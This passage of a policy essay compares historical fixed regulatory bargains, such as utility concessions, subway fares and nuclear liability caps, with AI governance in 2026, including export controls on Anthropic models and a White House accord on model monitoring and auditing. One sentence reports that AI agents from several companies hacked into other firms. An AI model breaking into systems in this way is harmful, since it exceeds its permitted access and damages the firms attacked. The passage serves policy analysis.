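Anthropic negotiated, and on 26 June the government let it restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked harmless requests more often.

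Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models, tell them quickly about serious ways around its safeguards, and supply staff and computing power for government research. DW reported that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, seen by Reuters, listed conditions the company had accepted. No statute required any of this. The government obtained the new terms by withdrawing permission to sell a finished product, which is an example of the hold-up problem.

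### Is voluntary review a licensing regime?

The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the executive order is voluntary in name only. It argues that the export controls showed every developer what could happen to a company that resisted. Two weeks after the ban, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a wider release in July. It reportedly finished its framework for reviewing models in early August but did not publish it.

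Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, wording that supports the argument.

Reddy, in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, explains why a voluntary scheme might become compulsory even without a threat. The government helps choose who gets early access, so taking part can give a developer an advantage over its competitors. Since the benchmark is secret, a developer also has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered. After the events of June, Reddy thinks it unlikely that companies will make the scheme irrelevant by declining to take part.

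A White House spokeswoman called the order a "common-sense approach of collaborating with industry", according to IAPP. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order's purpose as stronger cybersecurity and continued American leadership. The administration defended the export controls separately, arguing that hostile users might get around the models' safeguards.

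The export controls did not break the order's promise about licensing, at least on a literal reading. The promise limits only what that section of the order authorises, and the Commerce Department relied on export law. It therefore protected developers much less than it appeared to.

The June letter imposed a licensing regime, because Anthropic needed official permission before any foreigner could use the two models. It is less clear whether other models face one. No general rule requires approval before a release, and OpenAI agreed to a request. But after a competitor lost its main product for 18 days, a company may not feel free to refuse. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the president's power.

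### The September accord

AI agents from several companies hacked into other firms during 2026, and the White House again chose a voluntary arrangement. On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

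Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent board members oversee the process. The accord has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes.

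The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the White House agreed on some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

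A company can meet the first deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since there is no deadline for finishing an audit. It could also abandon the accord later without breaking any law. But the pledge would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which California's SB 53 did not cover. The controls should stop models from getting into computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

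The signatories disagreed with the White House about what they had achieved. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Its text leaves room for turning the commitments into law.

### What an unfixed arrangement costs

Discretion lets a government act quickly. The Commerce Department stopped two models three days after their release, while federal regulators took 13 months to extend price limits across the western electricity market during California's crisis. If Fable had been as dangerous as officials feared, that speed could have prevented serious harm. Outsiders cannot judge whether it was that dangerous, because the government kept its reasons secret.

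The secrecy also left other developers without a standard to follow. Anthropic argued that if officials recalled every model with a similar weakness, nobody could release a new one, because it believes no developer can yet make a model impossible to misuse. Companies therefore need to know how serious a weakness must be before the government will act, and the June letter included no such threshold. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score a weakness by how much it helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could use it and how hard it is to find. Publishing the scale would give developers some warning, but it would not bind the government.

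Developers would also struggle to enforce the terms they do have. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to end a review after 30 days. In June, Anthropic got its models back online through negotiation. A company in that position has reasons to give way that are unrelated to safety. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its products at any time.

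Private negotiations also make it easier for officials to favour some companies or customers over others. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but an unpublished framework would make such favouritism hard to detect.

A new president can undo terms set by the last one. President Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months before President Trump revoked it. Less than 17 months later, Trump signed an order that gave agencies some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service. Trump's successor could revoke that order just as quickly, or keep it and use its secret benchmark for different purposes.

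Groups that usually disagree about regulation have asked Congress to replace these arrangements with a law. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) criticised the June ban because the public knew so little about it, and called for a legal framework for AI. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a dangerous model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process.

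## What the cases share, where they differ and which revision clauses worked

The table compares nine cases, beginning with Britain's electricity law of 1882. For cases that are still open, the last column gives the position in early December 2026.

| Case | What was fixed | What moved | Who could change it | Who bore the loss | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British electricity, 1882 | Towns' right to buy companies out after 21 years | Size and cost of power stations | Parliament | Investors, and towns without electric light | Parliament allowed 42 years after 6 years |
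| New York subway, 1913 | Five-cent fare for 49 years | Consumer prices and running costs | The city and the companies together | Investors, taxpayers and riders | The city bought the companies after 27 years and raised the fare after 35 |
| California electricity, 1998 | Retail rates | Wholesale prices | State commission or legislature | Utilities, then customers and taxpayers | Insolvency and a large rate increase after 3 years |
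| US telecommunications, 1996 | Two service categories | Spending shifted from telephone to broadband | Congress, and in practice the FCC until 2025 | Telephone customers | Definitions unchanged after 30 years |
| Spanish solar power, 2007 | Tariff for 25 years | Cost of panels | The cabinet, by decree | Electricity customers, then plant owners | Cuts after 3 years, repeal after 6 |
| US nuclear liability, 1957 | $560 million cap | Inflation and the number of reactors | Congress | Victims, if a severe accident had happened | Congress raised the cap about tenfold after 31 years |
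| Compute thresholds in California, New York and the EU | 10²⁶ or 10²⁵ operations | Efficiency of training | Legislatures, or the Commission in the EU | People at risk from models the laws miss | Thresholds unchanged |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | Efficiency of training | Congress; an official could only raise it | The same people, and states that want stricter rules | Not passed; the bill lapses in January 2027 |
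| Colorado's AI Act, the EU's delays and White House review | Duties and starting dates, but little at the White House | Political support, and technical standards that came late | Legislatures, or the president | People the rules would have protected, and developers facing unclear demands | Colorado replaced its Act after 2 years; the EU moved its date 6 days before it applied |

How long a bad term lasted depended mostly on who was losing money, how fast, and whether they could change the term themselves. California's frozen rates lasted three years and New York's fare lasted 35, largely because California's utilities lost money much faster.

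### Who gains from an outdated term

When a fixed term becomes outdated, somebody usually benefits. New York's riders came to pay about half the real fare of 1913, Spain's first solar investors earned more than officials had intended, and broadband companies did not have to pay the universal service charge on telephone revenue. To keep these gains, they only had to block changes, which is easier when several bodies must approve them. When a few New York councillors proposed an eight-cent fare, the majority refused because the five-cent fare appealed to voters, according to Time's *Mixed Blessing*.

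Change usually came after the losing side stopped investing or ran out of money. British investors put little into electricity supply until they expected Parliament to lengthen the purchase period, though a share crash had also frightened them. California's commission approved a large rate increase only after the utilities were insolvent.

Parties that lost out also sued, but their lawsuits more often changed who paid than the term itself. Foreign investors in Spain won compensation awards that remained largely unpaid, and the old tariff stayed repealed. The Interborough lost its case for a seven-cent fare.

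A company that cannot raise its price can give customers less for the same price. New York's subway companies cut staff, put off investment and cleaned less, according to The Metropole. The fixed fare therefore hurt riders as well as the companies, because service got worse, but politicians could still take credit for keeping the fare at five cents.

Delay is especially likely when people cannot agree on who should bear the loss. The gap between California's wholesale and retail prices produced a deficit of more than $14 billion. Resources for the Future's *Drawing Lessons from the California Power Crisis* notes that shareholders, customers, taxpayers and power producers all wanted somebody else to cover it.

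Some corrections happened without a crisis. Parts of the nuclear liability bargain kept expiring, which led Congress to revise it without a bankruptcy or a catastrophic accident. Spain's government could cut the solar tariff by decree, without waiting for investors to agree. Colorado replaced its AI law before anyone had built a business around it.

Some corrections went too far. In 1888 Lord Salisbury, by then prime minister, told the House of Lords that Parliament had made "exceedingly bad bargains" with gas and water companies and might have gone to the opposite extreme with electricity, according to Hansard. California went from restricting long-term power contracts to signing about $50 billion of them at crisis prices.

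### What happens to ordinary contracts

Most of the older cases are famous because they went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often fixed terms fail. Latin American concessions provide a much larger sample. A concession lets a private company run a public service such as a road or water system, usually for 20 to 30 years, and keep what users pay. The assets then return to the government.

*Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) covers 307 transport and water concessions in Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (Guasch, 2004) uses the wider World Bank dataset behind that sample, which also includes energy and telecommunications. Guasch counted a change as a renegotiation only if it was significant and the contract had not provided for it, which excluded scheduled price adjustments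 and reviews. *Opening the Black Box of Contract Renegotiations* (Bitran, Nieto-Parra and Robledo, 2013) covers 61 of the 62 road concessions in Chile, Colombia and Peru.

| Study | Contracts | Share renegotiated | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guasch and colleagues | 307, from 1989 to 2000 | 53% (162 contracts) | 3.5 years after signing, on average |
| Guasch | More than 1,000, from 1985 to 2000 | 30%, or 41.5% without telecommunications | 2.2 years after the award, on average |
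| Bitran and colleagues | 61, from 1993 to 2010 | 82% (50 contracts) | First change always within 3 years |

The 50 road contracts that changed went through more than 540 renegotiations, or about 11 each. A contract whose written terms were fixed for decades could therefore become the starting point for bargaining almost at once.

The studies differ on who usually asked for the changes. Guasch and colleagues count 94 renegotiations that governments started, 53 that companies started and 15 that they started together. In Guasch's wider sample, companies made 61 percent of the requests and governments 26 percent. All but one of the 94 government requests came from Brazil or Mexico, so the balance may depend heavily on which countries a sample includes. But Bitran and colleagues also found that governments started most of the changes in the three countries they studied.

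Elections help explain the government requests. Guasch and colleagues found that 79 percent of these requests came after the first national election following the award, while company requests were spread more evenly. In the road sample, governments added especially expensive works in their last year in office and left more of the bill to their successors. *Renegotiations in Public-Private Partnerships* argues that accounting rules let governments use such contracts to avoid legislative control of their spending.

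Companies generally gained from renegotiation. In Guasch's sample, 62 percent of renegotiations raised prices and 19 percent lowered them, while 69 percent delayed the company's investment targets. Taxpayers can also lose heavily. In 1997, Mexico bailed out a programme of 52 private toll highways at an estimated cost of $7 billion to $12 billion.

Some bidders probably expected to renegotiate. When governments chose the company that offered users the lowest price, 60 percent of contracts were renegotiated, compared with 11 percent when they chose the one that offered the government the most money. Demsetz proposed the first method for franchise auctions. Excluding telecommunications, 46 percent of competitively auctioned contracts were renegotiated, compared with only 8 percent of those negotiated directly. Guasch thinks this was because companies that negotiated directly had already obtained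 generous terms.

The samples show that contracts often change, but not whether the right terms changed. An unchanged contract might be working well or might be too hard to change. The figures are also a poor guide to how often AI laws will change, because two parties to a contract can agree privately on new terms, whereas a legislature has to pass an amendment. Guasch found renegotiation in 40 percent of concessions whose regulatory rules were in the contract, 28 percent of those with rules in a decree and 17 percent of those with rules in a law.

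Governments can make early renegotiation less common. Chile cut the investment added through renegotiation during construction about thirtyfold, according to research described in *De nuevo renegociando las concesiones* (Bitran, 2021).

### Indexation

The concession data support prices that adjust. A price cap sets the most a company may charge, while rate-of-return regulation adjusts the price to cover costs and a set profit. The parties renegotiated 42 percent of concessions with price caps, compared with 13 percent of those with rate-of-return regulation. However, a company has less reason to reduce its costs when its prices adjust to cover them.

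Linking a term to a published index avoids that problem because the company cannot affect the index. Indexing to consumer prices worked for the payments that reactor owners would owe after an accident, but it failed for Spain's solar tariff because panel prices were falling. The universal service formula is also limited because it adjusts only the rate, not the revenue it applies to.

A contract can also have an adjustable end date. Chile has used road contracts that last until the company has collected a set amount of revenue, adjusted for interest. Companies bid by naming the amount they need, and the lowest bid wins.

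Suppose a company bids $100 million for a road contract that ends once the road has earned that amount, ignoring interest. The contract would last 10 years if the road earned $10 million a year and 20 years if it earned $5 million. Under a fixed 15-year contract, the company would collect either $150 million or $75 million, so one side would have a strong reason to reopen the terms. The Cato Institute's *Public-Private Partnerships* reports that the parties renegotiated Chile's adjustable contracts significantly less often than its fixed-term ones. However, the company gains little from attracting more drivers, because extra traffic only ends the contract sooner.

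Britain also considered a formula for the price of buying out its electricity companies, but Parliament changed the purchase date instead. According to Hansard, one peer suggested in 1888 that towns pay a price based on the company's average share value over the previous seven years, as the government did when it bought railways in India. This would have given a company that expanded late in its term a better chance of recovering the money.

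An indexation formula removes the need to negotiate each price change, but somebody still has to enforce it, because officials can refuse to apply it. The water concession in Limeira, Brazil, provided for automatic price adjustments, but the city denied one. Guasch and colleagues report that the mayor called the contract, which a previous administration had signed, unfair to the city.

### Periodic review

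A scheduled review is useful only if it comes soon enough and can change the term under review. Spain's first tariff review was due after the solar boom had ended, and it could not affect existing plants. California reviews its AI definitions every year, but the review produces only a recommendation.

Reviewing prices too soon creates a different problem, because a company that expects an early review can bid low to win the contract and then ask for more. Guasch therefore recommends waiting at least five years before the first price review, unless an event named in the contract happens sooner. A company that asks for renegotiation would pay a large fee, refunded only if its claim succeeded, and outside experts could help officials judge the claim.

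Five years is far too long to leave a compute threshold unchanged. If training becomes six times more efficient each year, developers could reach the same capability five years later with 1/7,776 of the original computation.

Reviews triggered by events can respond faster. Spain's 2008 decree automatically cut the tariff for new solar plants when applications surged. A legislature could require a decision on its compute threshold whenever a model below the threshold scored as well on tests as the best models above it. Developers and officials would then argue about the tests, but the argument would start when the threshold had become outdated.

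Frequent reviews can also lead investors to demand a higher return, which customers may have to pay for. Guasch and colleagues report that the water regulator in Buenos Aires allowed a 3.5 percent price increase for each percentage point added to the company's cost of capital. If fear of future reviews added two points, water would cost 7 percent more.

### Delegated updating

Letting an agency update a number works best when Congress gives the agency a clear purpose and the power to change the number as much as necessary. The FCC raised its minimum speed for advanced broadband 500-fold without a new statute. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, an official could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

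An agency with enough power may still choose not to use it. California's utility commission could have ended the rate freeze months before the utilities collapsed. A deadline can help. Forbearance petitions, for example, succeed automatically if the FCC does not deny them in time. But this works only if inaction leads to a safe result, and letting an AI safety duty lapse because an official was late would be reckless.

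Companies may also gain influence over the agency. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that technology companies lobby harder to shape a rule because they have more at stake in it than any ordinary member of the public. Regulators may also go easy on companies they hope to work for later. Even an independent agency can become slow because it must complete required analyses and prepare to defend each rule in court.

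The Latin American evidence is more encouraging. Guasch found that 17 percent of concessions were renegotiated where a regulatory body existed, compared with 61 percent where none did. Countries with regulators may have had better governments in other ways, but Guasch and colleagues also found that renegotiation was less likely with a regulator after they allowed for economic shocks and differences between contracts. The benefit was especially important where institutions were weak and politicians were likely to break promises.

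### Sunsets

Price-Anderson has the best record of any bargain in the table, in large part because of its expiry dates. The dates worked partly because only the cover for new reactors expired, so a missed deadline put pressure on the industry without leaving existing plants or their neighbours unprotected.

If the whole bargain expires on a set date, the bargaining over its renewal could be much worse. Each side can refuse a reasonable compromise and hope the other gives way first, especially a side that would suffer less from a lapse. If safety duties expired along with the companies' protection, a developer that cared little about the protection could wait for both to lapse. Legislators can avoid this by making only the protection expire.

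The date also has to suit the life of the investment. Britain's 21-year purchase clause discouraged companies from expanding as the purchase date approached. An AI model earns its revenue over months, so a law could expire every few years without discouraging investment in most models. Data centres last longer, but their owners can use them for other models and customers if a rule changes.

A legislature can also give up the benefits of a sunset, as Congress did when it extended Price-Anderson by 40 years.

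### Standards in place of numbers

Legislatures have to do more work to write a precise rule, while companies, officials and judges have to do more work to apply a broad standard. A speed limit of 60 miles an hour, for example, is easy to follow but may be too high for a wet road. A ban on driving at an unreasonable speed suits any road, but drivers have to guess what a court will consider unreasonable. Dickinson uses a similar comparison to distinguish rules from standards.

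According to Guasch, the parties renegotiated 18 percent of concessions that set goals for service, compared with 70 percent of those that specified how much the company had to invest. A town that needs reliable water may still want it in 20 years, even if the company can then supply it with different equipment.

London's Underground also had a broader financial rule than New York's fixed fare. According to Time, it had to make a profit each year without a subsidy, and it charged more for longer journeys. Managers could respond to higher costs without breaking a contract, but passengers were less certain what they would pay.

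Broad wording gives officials more freedom to change policy even when the technology has not changed, as the FCC did with broadband. A law can reduce this risk by using a numerical threshold to identify the companies it covers and a standard to describe what they must do. California's SB 53 does something similar by requiring large developers to write and update their own safety frameworks, but its standard does not apply to models that fall below the threshold.

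### The case for leaving new technology to general law

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks legislatures should rarely write laws for a particular technology. In his account, people marvel at an invention, then fear it and demand new laws before anyone understands its effects. Legislators cannot know how people will use the invention, and the largest companies help write rules that smaller rivals struggle to follow.

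He would rely mainly on the law of contract, fraud, negligence and property, which judges can apply to new facts. Companies could try new products without permission, and courts would hold them responsible if they caused harm.

One of his main examples is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it when few people used computers, to punish hackers who broke into sensitive ones. A 1996 amendment extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. Because the Act also punished a person who "exceeds authorized access", an employee who checked personal email against company policy could arguably face a lawsuit or prosecution. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, in the case of a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for personal reasons.

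Britain's 1882 Electric Lighting Act supports part of Dickinson's argument. According to Hansard, Lord Thurlow, who proposed the 1888 amendment, said Parliament had regulated electric lighting when it was "a then almost unknown science". But Parliament could not have left the matter to general law, because companies needed permission to dig up the streets. General law would not have been enough for nuclear power either, because companies refused to build reactors without a limit on their liability.

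Dickinson's own examples also show that broad language can become outdated. The courts took 35 years to settle the meaning of the vague phrase that caused the trouble with the computer fraud law. He notes that Congress tried to make the Copyright Act of 1976 independent of any particular technology, but home video recorders and streaming still led to disputes that Congress had not foreseen. Judges can adapt a law gradually, but they have to wait for a suitable case.

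The best reply to Dickinson is that some harms are too large to handle afterwards. A court can order a company to pay for a disaster, but victims will not receive more than the company and its insurers can pay. They also need evidence of what went wrong, which may exist only inside the company. Laws that require companies to report incidents and publish safety plans can supply that evidence and make ordinary lawsuits more effective.

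Dickinson's objection to prior permission does not apply to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, because neither requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. It is a stronger objection to proposals for federal charters and licences, which could keep new companies out of the market.

### How AI developers differ from utilities

Utilities wanted rigid terms to protect sunk investment that took decades to recover. An AI developer also spends heavily before it earns anything from a model, but it usually replaces the model within months. The developer can use the same chips to train the next model or rent them out.

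Developers therefore have a weaker case for a promise that lasts decades. They can still face the hold-up problem, as Anthropic did when the government stopped foreigners from using two finished models. But a time limit on emergency orders and a right to go to court would address that risk without locking in a compute threshold.

The laws of California, New York and the EU also give developers much less than older bargains gave utilities. They do not guarantee a price, limit liability or keep competitors out. This makes them closer to ordinary regulation than to a bargain, so a developer would have little basis for claiming compensation if a legislature lowered a threshold. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would partly change this.

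Unlike a water company, which cannot move its pipes to another city, a developer can train a model in one place and sell it in another. It can therefore threaten to delay or withhold a product if a government adopts rules it dislikes. Such threats are more likely to make governments weaken their rules than to lock them in place. They are less convincing in a large market, where the developer would lose more customers.

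Competition can weaken such threats. In Guasch's data, the parties renegotiated only 9.7 percent of electricity concessions but 74.4 percent of water and sanitation concessions. Guasch attributes the low rate in energy partly to competition, because governments could turn to another supplier if one threatened to leave. Governments also have several AI developers to choose from. A small group of developers can organise its lobbying more easily than thousands of companies can, but the developers' interests may differ, as Anthropic's support for a lower threshold suggests.

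Regulatory terms for AI can become outdated much faster than most of those in the older cases. New York's nickel fare took seven years to lose half its value. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by half in less than five months. California's wholesale electricity prices moved even faster, but they later fell. Gains in training efficiency are unlikely to reverse, because developers will probably retain the knowledge behind them.

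The closest older case is probably the universal service charge. Broadband companies avoid it because it applies to telephone revenue, not because they have a contract that protects them or a legal right to a return on their networks. Similarly, a developer can avoid some duties by training a capable model with less than 10²⁶ operations. In both cases, more of the activity that matters takes place outside the old definition.

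Telephone customers can see the charge on their bills and cancel the service, while people at risk from a dangerous AI model may not know that it exists or that the law fails to cover it. The cost of California's rate freeze became obvious within months, but an outdated AI threshold may produce no visible loss until something goes wrong.
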